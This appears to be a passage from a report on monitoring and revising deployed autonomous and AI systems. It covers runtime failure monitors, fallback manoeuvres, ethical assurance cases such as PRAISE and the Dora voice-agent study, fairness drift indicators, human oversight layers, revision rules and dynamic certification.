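In newer tests, detector performance depended heavily on the type of anomaly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine types of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect. The best detector for changes in how the craft moved was slow to respond, and delayed sensor readings were hard to distinguish from normal operation. Operators would need to test a detector on each kind of change that could undermine their own claims.

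A system can make a serious error in a familiar scene. A car may have detected thousands of pedestrians in daylight and still miss one who is partly hidden. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) notes that recent out-of-distribution methods for object detectors look for new kinds of object rather than missed pedestrians. The Cruise car classed its collision as a side impact and followed the planned response. Its software already had that category, so checking whether the category was familiar would not have revealed the mistake.

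Monitoring the system's behaviour can catch some of these errors. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent. Inconsistent plans can be a sign that the robot is hesitating between two ways round an obstacle. But a stalled robot may produce the same plan repeatedly, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to judge whether the task is progressing. Neither check would help if the robot steadily and efficiently carried out the wrong task.

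### When stopping is dangerous

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe fallback state that keeps risk as low as possible until someone resolves the problem. Engineers call the action that brings a vehicle to this state a minimum-risk manoeuvre. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops both affect safety after a fault.

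A system needs more than one fallback, because the right response to an alarm depends on where the system is and which parts still work. In San Francisco, the Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but on a level crossing or in a fast motorway lane, staying put could be the worst choice. As an example with invented figures, suppose that a car's front camera fails on a motorway. Stopping in the lane carries a 2% chance of a collision, while using radar to move to the hard shoulder carries a 0.5% chance, so the car should move. If heavy rain also weakens the radar and raises the risk of moving to 5%, the car should stop in the lane and warn other drivers.

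A system may be able to continue safely with reduced abilities. Hartsell and colleagues also simulated an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. When one thruster's efficiency fell to 60%, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. After the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15. The vehicle could also return home or surface, but surfacing would be a poor choice with a ship overhead. Software that scores patients can stop by withholding the score, which is safe only if staff have the time and skill to assess the patient without it.

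Operators should therefore record where and how each fallback ends. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, *ADS* (2026), a comment on the reporting rules by the engineering society SAE, had pointed out a gap in the text. Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach its fallback state when it needed to, but not one that reached that state by stopping in an unsafe place.

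## Keeping watch on fairness, autonomy, privacy and dignity

A monitor that detects a failed camera or an unfamiliar image provides little evidence about whether a system treats people fairly, lets them refuse, protects their privacy or respects their dignity. To monitor these values, an operator first has to turn each one into a claim that evidence could support or undermine. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but have tested them much less than methods for safety claims.

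### Turning a value into a claim

Burr and Leslie build an ethical assurance case through repeated reflection, action and justification. Their example is a hypothetical hospital tool that sorts incoming patients by how likely they are to get worse.

Reflection means asking which values the tool could affect, and for whom. If many local people have poor working conditions and the model has no data on this, its estimates of their risk may be wrong. The team then writes a goal. Burr and Leslie suggest a claim that names the tool, its users, the setting and the value, because "This tool is fair" would be too vague. Their suggested claim is that the use of the tool by healthcare professionals in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity.

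Action means working to make the claim true. The team might ask clinicians and social care workers who know the area whether some patients find it harder to get diagnostic tests. If so, the hospital's records will be wrong about how common a disease is among those patients, and the model will learn the error.

Justification means linking the evidence to the claim. Suppose tests show the model satisfies a mathematical fairness constraint. Unless the constraint is the right one for this hospital, that result doesn't support the claim that the model's outputs are fair. Burr and Leslie call such a linking premise a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In their example, the warrant is that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the constraint after discussing the options.

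People's idea of fairness may change while the test results stay the same, as with the taxi company's promise of equal waiting times. An operator should therefore review the choice of constraint from time to time, as well as the model's score.

Burr and Leslie want teams to set thresholds early in the project for declining performance after deployment, and to revise them as they learn from use. If the decline is serious, the team retrains or withdraws the model. Burr and Leslie describe the assurance case as a living document that stakeholders can continue to challenge. However, they do not specify indicators for fairness or explainability, how often to check them, or who must respond.

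### PRAISE and the BIG argument

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a more detailed template called PRAISE. Its main claim is that using a system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Here "acceptable" means that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to use the system. This standard draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and assumes that people are looking for terms that others could also accept. An objection made only to get a bigger share does not defeat the claim, and majority approval is not enough to establish it.

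PRAISE takes four principles from medical ethics:

- beneficence: the system brings real benefits to identified groups
- non-maleficence: it does not cause unjustified harm, which includes discrimination and invasions of privacy as well as injury
- respect for human autonomy: it does not deceive people or unduly steer them, and they can give or refuse informed consent and stop it if necessary
- justice: the benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy are distributed equitably.

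Transparency supports all four, because people can judge the claims only if they have enough true, relevant and clear information. Dignity comes under autonomy.

The team records each group's benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy in three tables, then compares the groups. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robotaxi service. If human taxi drivers lose work and receive nothing in return, the service fails the test, however safely the cars drive. The team also checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example by leaving out disabled passengers. Specialists and affected people then discuss the remaining trade-offs and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. An independent person, such as an ethicist, should attend to stop the most powerful parties from dominating.

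PRAISE gives more detail than Burr and Leslie about what to monitor after deployment. It calls for monitoring each benefit and each hazard throughout the system's life. In the robotaxi example, the council might publish air quality measurements and re-evaluate the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold. That is close to a complete indicator with a revision rule, and it concerns a benefit other than safety. But Porter and colleagues describe no similar monitoring step for constraints on autonomy. They also acknowledge that how to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy and loss of autonomy is still an open question.

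Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place PRAISE, the ethics argument, at the top of a larger safety case, above arguments about the safety of the whole system and of each AI model in it. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. This structure requires engineers to consider how much a safety measure reduces fairness or freedom. It also draws attention to how a loss of autonomy can make a system less safe. For example, clinicians who do not feel able to disagree with a system's advice cannot be relied on to catch its mistakes.

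Habli and colleagues describe a safety case for AI as living and dynamic, but their paper is about how the case is structured and adds little on how an operator should revise the ethical part when new evidence arrives.

### A voice agent that telephones patients

The first trial of PRAISE on a real system was a study of Dora, an AI voice agent made by Ufonia. Dora telephones patients for routine consultations, such as check-ups after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports that 12 National Health Service trusts had already commissioned Dora.

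Evidence about Dora was encouraging before the ethics study began. Researchers compared its recommendations after cataract surgery with those of an ophthalmologist who did not know what Dora had recommended. Dora picked out 94% of the patients whom the ophthalmologist thought needed attention and cleared 86% of the others. In a separate study of 170 patients with an average age of 76, the median likelihood of recommending Dora was 9 out of 10.

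The ethics study team, which included three Ufonia employees, worked through the PRAISE template in four workshops. They found benefits, but also an unexpected risk to frontline clinicians, particularly to their autonomy. The earlier figures could not have revealed this risk because they measured Dora's accuracy and patients' opinions. Porter and colleagues had described the general problem. A system may respond to different facts from those a professional would consider, yet the consequences still involve the professional. A clinician working with Dora might, for example, have to act on the results of a conversation they would have conducted differently.

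As a result, the team made clinicians' autonomy a priority for evaluation. Kaas and colleagues say the framework can also help a team start to design adjustments that share the benefits, risks and constraints more evenly. They present their findings as interim and open to revision, and were planning workshops with a wider range of stakeholders. The argument needs those workshops because six authors, though they can identify objections, cannot establish on everyone's behalf that nobody could reasonably reject Dora.

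Porter and colleagues had suggested three signs that PRAISE was working: teams find it practical, it reveals issues that other methods miss, and it leads to changes that make the system's effects more equitable. The Dora study provides some evidence of the first two. Evidence of the third would require comparing clinicians' and patients' experiences before and after a change.

Kaas and colleagues want teams to build the ethical argument before deployment and review it against the system's actual effects afterwards. Dora was already in routine use, so their study shows that an operator can start late, though this makes it harder to establish how much freedom clinicians had before the system arrived.

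An operator could use figures from the same paper to monitor fairness. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of these (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. The other 273 patients, more than a quarter, did not complete a call. Dora works on an ordinary landline, which helps people who do not use the internet. But if patients with poor hearing or limited English are much less likely to finish the conversation, Dora's accuracy in completed calls is a poor measure of how well it serves them. A hospital could check this by comparing completion rates between groups and asking some patients what went wrong.

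### Rules that a robot follows as it works

Another approach is to build ethical limits into the system's behaviour. A SLEEC rule is a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural rule for a machine, with stated exceptions. Habli and colleagues suggest that such rules could supply part of the evidence for an ethics argument. Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home. Its users will sometimes be partly undressed, so it also controls the curtains and heating, and its rules have to cover privacy and dignity as well as dressing.

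De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, present software called SLEEC@run.time that enforces these rules during operation. Their scenario is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that helps people with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. It has nine rules. One of them applies during training sessions, when the patient is not exercising. By default, the robot waits for a minute and then shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions:

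1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks them through a screen how they are and what they would prefer, such as a longer rest.
3. If they have physical problems because of the exercises, it tells them that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

The default response promotes the patient's health. The second exception puts the patient's own choice ahead of finishing the exercise, and the third puts avoiding harm ahead of it.

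The order of the exceptions matters, because the robot considers each one only if all the earlier ones apply. If C₀ is the condition that starts the rule and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the exceptions, the robot carries out response i when every condition from C₀ to Cᵢ is true and the next one is false. This leads to the following responses when a patient is not exercising:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problems? | What the robot does |
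|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourages the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks what the patient would prefer |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

Under this rule, the robot shows another exercise to a patient who finishes all the repetitions in pain, but first encourages a patient who stops early because of pain. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a session when a patient merely lacked motivation. They say the robot's ordinary software, not the SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical problems. A patient in moderate pain might still reasonably object, because the order determines whose discomfort counts and when.

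The software applies the rules in a loop known as MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge. Suppose that a patient stops after eight of ten repetitions and the robot has not yet encouraged them:

1. Monitor: the software takes readings from the robot's sensors and turns them into simple statements. It is training time, the patient is not exercising, and they did fewer repetitions than expected.
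2. Analyse: it checks these statements against the rules and finds that the first exception applies.
3. Plan: it selects the required response, which is to encourage the patient.
4. Execute: it translates the response into tasks, such as speaking a sentence. The robot's own control software carries them out ahead of anything else it had planned.

The loop then starts again. If the patient still does not move, the statement "already encouraged" is now true, so the robot asks what they would prefer.

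The rules are separate from the robot's main control software, so people can replace them while the robot is in service. This is useful for dynamic assurance because, if patients complain that the robot is too pushy, the centre can change the rule without redesigning the robot. But the loop cannot detect that a rule is too pushy, so the centre has to learn this from its patients and staff.

### What the robot's perfect score measures

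De Sanctis and colleagues tested their software on 750 generated cases, each with random values for the conditions in the nine rules. In all 750, the software's response matched the one they had worked out from the rules. The average delay was 76 milliseconds and the longest was 104. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of this on average. Speed is not a problem at the size of this example, but in further tests the evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses would make evaluation take about four times as long.

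The perfect score shows that the software follows its rules, but the test doesn't measure whether those rules are right. If a patient completes the repetitions in pain and the robot shows the next exercise, that counts as a success.

Another of the nine rules illustrates the same limitation. When a patient who cares about privacy is in a room that is too warm, the robot is meant to ask permission to keep the door open. As printed, the rule ends with an exception under which the robot does nothing if permission "was not asked". Read literally, that exception would stop the robot from ever asking. This may only be a wording error, but a test that takes its expected answers from the rules cannot catch such errors.

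The test also left out perception, because the researchers' software supplied the conditions directly. In a real session the robot would have to work out whether a patient had physical problems. If it recognised each of the four conditions for alerting a nurse 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would recognise all four only 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and fail to follow the rule in nearly one case in five. The researchers demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which chose the correct responses, but that prototype could not yet apply time limits such as the one-minute wait.

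To check the content of the rules, the team interviewed four academic experts who had published research on SLEEC methods. The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, and their comments led to changes. One expert suggested a rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of tiredness during an exercise, unless they have said that they prefer to exercise in silence. This criticism is useful, but patients and nurses, who were not included in the validation, might have raised different problems.

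The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data when the patient has not consented. Two saw this as protecting autonomy and another saw it as a legal requirement, which was the view the team adopted. The robot behaves the same either way, but the reason affects what the centre should monitor. The centre could check compliance with the law by looking for data shared without recorded consent, but to check respect for autonomy it would also have to find out whether patients understood the request and felt free to refuse.

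De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the set of rules is complete, so they treat the robot's behaviour as acceptable whenever no rule applies. They acknowledge that the set may be incomplete. For example, a patient might feel humiliated because the robot counts failed repetitions aloud in front of others, but the software won't detect a problem if nobody has written a rule about that.

### What operators can count and what they have to ask

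Some ethical claims can be monitored with indicators much like those used for safety. For others, a count covers only part of the claim, so the operator also has to hear from the people affected.

| Claim | What to count | What the count leaves out | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is equally reliable for different groups. | Missed cases and false alarms in each group | Whether equal error rates are the right meaning of fairness | Deliberation with the groups affected |
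| It acts only with consent. | Times when the system or its staff went ahead after a refusal | Whether people understood the choice and felt free to refuse | Interviews |
| It protects privacy. | Records shared with unauthorised people | Whether people find permitted recording intrusive | Complaints and interviews |
| Clinicians can use their own judgement. | How often they reject the system's advice | Whether they agree with it or feel pressure to accept it | Confidential interviews |
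| It treats people with dignity. | Very little | Most of what matters | Complaints, observation and interviews |

The consent indicator, unlike an error rate, can have a threshold of zero, because a single ignored refusal is enough to require an investigation.

The rate at which clinicians reject advice is harder to interpret. If it falls from 12% to 3%, the advice may have improved, or clinicians may have become too busy or too worried to challenge it. The operator cannot tell which from the rate alone. Requiring clinicians to reject at least 5% of recommendations would make matters worse, because they would reject some just to meet the target.

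Rule-breaking can also be a misleading indicator. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care, where the procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, nurses may have to give the drug at once and get the prescription later. An indicator that counted every such case as a violation would discourage a justified adjustment, and an AI system that required an electronic prescription might prevent it. The operator needs to ask nurses why they depart from the procedure before deciding what to count.

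### A fairness gap behind a steady average

Fairness drift occurs when a gap between groups opens or widens after approval. An overall score can hide it. In an invented example, a hospital uses a voice agent to decide which patients should speak to a clinician. The agent relies on speech recognition from an outside supplier, as Dora does. The supplier updates its software, which now understands most callers slightly better but has more trouble with a strong regional accent.

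| Patients who need a clinician | Number | Referred before the update | Referred after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the regional accent | 100 | 90 (90%) | 81 (81%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 810 (90%) | 819 (91%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

The overall rate is unchanged, because a gain of one percentage point for 900 people cancels out a loss of nine points for 100. Patients with the accent are now more than twice as likely as the others to be missed (19% against 9%). The drift is in the relation between what callers say and what the software registers, not in the patients or their illnesses.

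The hospital could choose an indicator that raises an alarm if the agent misses more than 15 of the last 100 patients with the accent who needed a clinician. If the agent still missed 10% of them, as it did before the update, the indicator would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the agent missed 19%, the indicator would detect the problem about 80% of the time.

A smaller hospital might see only ten such patients a month. Even if nothing had changed, the agent would miss two or more of them in about 26% of months, so a monthly figure would be almost useless. Collecting 100 cases would take ten months, and patients could be harmed in the meantime. The hospital could get an answer sooner by pooling results with other hospitals, or by testing each update on recorded calls from people with different accents before using it.

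As with the delivery robot, the agent's own records will not show whom it missed, so a clinician has to recheck a random sample of the people it did not refer. The hospital also has to record each patient's accent, which may intrude on privacy. Burr and Leslie point out that dividing data more finely helps to reveal unfair treatment but exposes more about individuals, so teams have to decide how much detail to use. The hospital could ask patients for permission and keep this information separate from their medical records.

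Monitoring only the size of the gap is not enough, because the gap would also disappear if the agent became worse for everyone else and referred only 81% of them. A gap narrowed this way in one of Davis and colleagues' surgical models. An operator should therefore set a minimum standard for each group as well as a limit on the gap.

Even with both indicators, the hospital has to ask patients what they would accept. Patients with the accent might tolerate a slightly higher error rate if they could easily choose to speak to a person, but might reject the service even at equal error rates if they could not.

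### When numbers crowd out argument

Participants at the 2021 York workshop warned that quantitative evidence can crowd out qualitative argument. This could happen with the voice agent. Its referral rates might be updated daily, while clinicians are interviewed twice a year. A manager deciding whether to expand the service would have a current figure of 90% and a five-month-old report that some clinicians felt under pressure. The figure is more recent and easier to compare, but it has no bearing on the clinicians' complaint.

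Relying mainly on discussion would also be risky. Patients whom the agent wrongly cleared may never know it made a mistake, so they have no reason to complain. Nobody at a public meeting would notice nine extra missed cases among 100 people. Counting can protect people who are too few, too ill or too poorly informed to speak up.

A better solution is to give qualitative evidence its own place in the assurance case, with someone responsible for it and a revision rule. For example, the hospital could agree that if two clinicians independently report pressure to accept the agent's advice, it will hold a review within a month, whatever the referral rates are. The review would consider their reasons instead of turning their reports into a score.

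How an operator consults people also matters. Burr and Leslie distinguish deliberation, in which people hear one another's reasons and may change their minds, from opinion polling, which only adds up the views they already hold. But deliberation is slow, and its results depend on who takes part. The independent ethicist that Porter and colleagues suggest would help only if that person could criticise the operator without losing the job.

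### The danger of ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical language or procedures to make a project look acceptable without changing anything that matters. An ethical assurance case could work well for this, since a detailed diagram looks rigorous to people who have no time to read it. Burr and Leslie reply that the method makes ethics washing harder because a team has to link each claim to its actions and evidence, so critics can find the weak points.

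This defence works only if critics can see and understand the case. Burr and Leslie note that an organisation can hide a problem by releasing more documents than anyone can read, and that automated reporting could leave developers further removed from the ethical questions. They also discuss a safety case whose serious flaws were not caught in time. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Producing the aircraft's safety case had become a box-ticking exercise, and an independent review after the loss found that the case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers.

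The evidence from safety cases gives only limited support to ethical assurance cases, which have a much shorter record. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopted them largely because the approach seemed sensible. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page says that the framework could point to a "gold standard", and cites the Dora study as an example of PRAISE in action. The researchers in that study collaborated with the company that makes Dora. This gave them clinical knowledge and access to the system, and they still reported a risk even though doing so was not in the company's commercial interest. Even so, the exercise would inspire more confidence if people with no stake in Dora repeated it.

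An operator can make ethics washing harder by recording each objection, who raised it, what changed as a result and, if nothing changed, why not. If the hospital's record showed 40 objections and no changes in two years, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that its consultations were genuine. The record should also show whether any objection could have forced the operator to restrict or pause the service, because if none could, the operator can consult people indefinitely without putting its plans at risk.

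## Choosing an intervention and checking that it worked

Once a monitor, an audit or a complaint reveals a problem, someone needs the authority and means to act. A remedy, a change meant to remove the cause, may take months to develop, so operators often need a quicker intervention to protect people in the meantime.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into three layers. One of their examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans:

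- real-time oversight: the radiologist who reports a scan compares the tool's answer with the images, and can override it before anyone acts on it
- systemic oversight: senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and system designers review results from many patients, for example every month or after an incident, and can restrict or suspend the tool or require an update
- compliance oversight: compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators check the tool against legal and contractual duties, and can order retraining or withdraw approval.

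A radiologist may notice one missed bleed but cannot tell from it that the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients. The safety staff can see that pattern in the monthly totals, but too late to help the patients already counted. The radiologist therefore needs both the power to correct errors and a way to report them to the safety staff.

Overseers also need the skill, time and willingness to intervene, and an option that suits the situation. Gaube and colleagues tried out their template for describing oversight on four examples. With it, they found a risk in one example, an automated hiring tool, that two designated overseers would each leave a decision to the other. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with a matrix of each person's responsibilities at each stage of a system's life. An outside assessor then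 interviews those people to check whether they are meeting their responsibilities. Both methods can expose gaps in a plan, but neither team has shown that its method reduces harm.

### The range of interventions

The table lists interventions from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Intervention | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved | Who usually has the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | A few minutes of an expert's time | The same error may recur in the next case | The person using the system |
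| Take over the task | Skilled staff who are ready to do it by hand | The system still cannot handle the situation | The user or a trained operator |
| Narrow the permitted conditions | The service is lost to some people or places | The fault may also occur within the new limits | The operator's senior staff, or a regulator |
| Pause the system | All its benefits, for as long as the pause lasts | The cause | The operator's senior staff, or a regulator |
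| Return to an earlier version | Any improvements made since | The older version's faults, and causes outside the software | The operator, if it controls versions; otherwise the supplier |
| Change or retrain the system | Development work and new tests | Faults that the change introduces | The developer, sometimes on a regulator's orders |
| Withdraw the system | Its benefits, permanently | The needs of people who relied on it | The operator, the manufacturer or a regulator |

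When people pause a tool, they still have to do the task it was helping with. In air traffic control, another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a controller can ignore a faulty route suggestion or switch off the software, but someone still has to guide the aircraft already in the air. A person with diabetes can suspend an automatic insulin system at any time, but then has to manage the doses by hand.

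Returning to an earlier version is most useful when an update caused the problem. In the example above of a voice agent that began to misunderstand a regional accent, restoring the old speech recognition software would help if the supplier still offered it. If callers or their illnesses had changed instead, the old version might do no better.

An operator should usually choose the narrowest intervention that covers the risk. But if it does not know how far the fault extends after a serious event, it should start with a broad restriction and relax it as engineers rule out possible causes.

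### Revision rules

A revision rule specifies in advance what must happen after a given kind of surprising event. It needs a trigger, a deadline, a named decision-maker, a default action if nobody decides in time, and a condition for resuming normal use. Without a default, the system keeps running while people argue, which benefits anyone who would lose money from a pause. Without a condition for resuming, managers may end a pause because customers complain, or leave a useful system off because nobody wants to take responsibility for restarting it.

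An operator needs to know how a system normally performs before setting sensible triggers. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined a brain-bleed detector used at a company that reports scans for 44 British hospitals. Thirty radiologists rechecked 1,315 randomly selected scans. The tool had flagged 96 of the 112 scans with bleeding (86%). It had also flagged 69 without bleeding, mostly because of patient movement, tumours or calcified tissue, so only 58% of its flags were correct. The auditors did not consider any of the 16 missed bleeds significant. However, they could see the tool's answers as they worked, and its manufacturer employed several of the paper's authors.

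The revision rules below are for a tool like this one. The roles are based on Gaube and colleagues' example, and the normal error rates are based on the audit. The deadlines, defaults and most of the thresholds are invented.

| Layer | Trigger | Who decides, and by when | Action | Default if nobody decides | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist disagrees with the tool. | The radiologist, before signing the report | Override the answer and log the error | The tool's answer goes no further without a signature | None; the rule covers one scan |
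| Real-time | The tool reports a bleed, but no more than two of five checking models agree. | The radiologist, while reading the scan | Read the scan without relying on the tool | The software marks the answer as doubtful | None; the rule covers one scan |
| Real-time | The tool gives no result within ten minutes. | The duty radiologist, at once | Move the scan to the ordinary urgent queue | The software moves it | The tool processes ten test scans correctly |
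| Systemic | It flags fewer than 100 or more than 150 of the last 1,000 scans. | The head of CT, within two working days | Look for changes in scanners, software or patients | The tool stops setting the order in which radiologists read scans | The head of CT explains the change and an audit finds no extra errors |
| Systemic | It missed more than 21 of the last 100 bleeds found by audit. | The clinical safety lead, within a week | Restrict the tool to scans it handles well, or pause it | Pause | A corrected version passes tests that include the missed scans |
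| Systemic | The share of bleeds missed differs by more than 10 percentage points between women and men, with 100 bleeds audited in each group. | The safety lead and patient representatives, within a month | Find the cause and decide whether to restrict the tool | A warning appears on unflagged scans from the group with more misses | A new audit finds a gap the panel accepts, with no rise in misses for either group |
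| Systemic | A patient suffers serious harm after the tool contributed to a missed bleed. | The medical director, the same day | Pause the tool for similar scans | Pause it for all scans | Engineers have found the cause and verified a remedy |
| Compliance | Staff use the tool outside its approval, for example on a child. | The compliance officer, within a day | Stop that use and make any report the law requires | The software blocks that use | The officer confirms that the block works |

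At the audited rates, the tool would flag about 125 scans in 1,000. Chance alone would put the number outside 100 to 150 in only about one or two checks out of 100. This check is quick because nobody has to confirm the diagnoses first.

The trigger for missed bleeds is slower but more informative. A tool that still missed one bleed in seven, as in the audit, would set it off about 2% of the time, while a tool that missed one in four would set it off about 79% of the time. The company would have to audit nearly 1,200 scans to find 100 bleeds. It had more than 27,000 eligible scans in four months, but an average hospital among the 44 would need over seven months to find that many bleeds, even if it audited every scan.

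The rule about checking models uses thresholds that Fang and colleagues set with advice from radiologists. When the tool reports no bleed, their monitor flags the answer as doubtful only if all five models disagree with it, because the tool's "no bleed" answers are rarely wrong. In nearly 5% of their scans, all five models agreed with a wrong answer. No threshold for agreement could catch those errors, so the hospital would still need audits.

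The rule about women and men applies a safety method to a claim about fairness. Pettet and colleagues found no link between errors and sex, but their audit included only 55 women and 57 men with bleeding. If an audit included 100 women and 100 men with bleeding, and the true miss rate was one in seven for both, a gap of more than 10 percentage points would appear by chance in fewer than one audit in 20. Patient representatives take part in the decision because statistics cannot determine whether a 10-point gap is acceptable.

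### Dynamic certification

A regulator can also build revision into the approval itself. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose certifying a system for particular uses in particular contexts, and revising the list of permitted combinations as evidence arrives. Delivering parcels by drone in a suburb is one combination, and delivering them in a city centre is another. They compare this to the way US regulators first approve a drug for limited uses and gradually allow broader ones.

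The proposal has three stages of testing:

- early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or a mathematical model, often while the design is still easy to change
- transitional testing takes place in realistic surroundings under close control, and testers deliberately look for conditions in which the system fails
- confirmatory testing is supervised use within the permitted pairs.

A surprise at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one. In the confirmatory stage, testers also check whether the system's definition of success matches what its users want, because a system can work exactly as its engineers intended and still implement values its users reject. This makes the approach relevant to ethical claims as well as safety.

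The main example is a drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. If the drone loses its radio connection, it has to land on the spot, where it might hit the robot. Designers model the area as a grid, with one probability of losing the connection and another of regaining it. At first they know little about either probability and assume the two are equal. On that assumption, the drone can complete its delivery without hitting the robot at least 93% of the time.

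Later tests may show that the two probabilities differ. The designers then use the model again to calculate the success rate for each combination. They might permit flights only where the probability of losing the connection is 0.15 or less. A suburb may meet this limit, but a city may not, because concrete buildings can block the signal. To add the city to the permitted list, the operator could fit a better radio or install more signal towers. It could also have the drone land only on roofs, out of the robot's way.

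Narrowing a permission is easier than widening it. A few failures in permitted conditions may be enough to justify a restriction, but widening requires evidence about conditions in which the system is not yet allowed to work. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that starts with daytime flights in rural areas and later earns permission to fly at night or over more people. Its daytime record is weak evidence of how well it would fly at night, so the operator would also need controlled night flights. The chapter also describes "deploy and monitor" as a recipe for repeated failures, because it exposes the public to problems that controlled tests could have found.

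*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes dynamic certification as a process that "terminates yet starts again", because the surroundings keep changing. The process is still a proposal, and the drone example is a simplified model with two machines. It also depends on regulators who can recognise good behaviour and on standards precise enough to enforce. The 2024 chapter acknowledges that both may be lacking.

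### Verifying a remedy

Suppose another hospital delivery robot fails to give way to a patient in one encounter out of 500. Engineers should first try to reproduce the failure. If they know only the overall rate, they need about 1,500 ordinary encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the records show that every failure involved a drip stand, and drip stands are present in one encounter in 20, then the robot fails in one of every 25 encounters with a drip stand. Staging 75 such encounters gives the same chance.

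The next step is to find the cause and check how much it matters. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation that used a model to predict which patients with chronic illnesses would need hospital care. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test. Laboratories had started using a new test kit after March. Clalit later ran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. The account implies that the shift made little difference to the predictions because the model gave the test little weight. Retraining would therefore have achieved little, and reverting to an earlier version of the model would not have corrected the altered test results.

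Engineers then have to test for new faults, because a new version can be worse overall even if it fixes the original problem. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate what an assessor can claim before testing the new version. Let p be the old version's known probability of failure, and c the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. The highest expected probability of failure that fits these beliefs is:

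1 − c(1 − p)

With p = 1/500 and c = 95%, the result is about 5.2%, or 26 times the old rate. It is so high because the calculation treats the remaining 5% of doubt as a chance that the new version always fails. Even an assessor who was certain that the new version was no worse could claim only the old rate of one failure in 500, not an improvement.

A partial fix can make the remaining fault harder to find. In an invented example, the old software has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes it fail once in 50 uses. Without the fault, it fails once in 100,000. If it passes 1,000 tests, the fault is almost certainly absent, and the expected failure rate is about 1 in 100,000. The new software is the same, except that its possible fault causes a failure only once in 1,000 uses. Software with this milder fault would pass all 1,000 tests about 37% of the time, so even after the new software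 passes them, its expected failure rate is about 5 in 100,000, although it was better than the old software before testing. Littlewood and colleagues warn against using beliefs about the old version as the starting point for assessing the new one, even if the new one is certainly better.

Before the new version affects anyone, the operator can run it alongside the old one on the same inputs, while people see and act on only the old version's answers. This suits the brain-bleed tool well, because if the two versions disagree on 40 scans out of 1,000, a radiologist can find out which makes fewer errors by checking only those 40. The operator would still need a separate audit to find errors that both versions make.

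Silent running is less informative for a robot. If the new software would have turned the robot left while the old software kept it going straight, nobody sees how a patient would have reacted to the turn. Silent running also cannot show whether staff would rely too much on the new version.

The hospital therefore needs to release the new version in stages, perhaps first on one ward with an observer, then on five, then everywhere. Three hundred trouble-free encounters on the first ward would rule out, with 95% confidence, a new fault that occurs more often than once in 100 encounters, but a rarer fault could remain undetected. Each stage needs its own revision rule, so that staff know when to return the robot to the previous stage. A regulator may also have to approve the new version, unless it agreed to that kind of update in advance.

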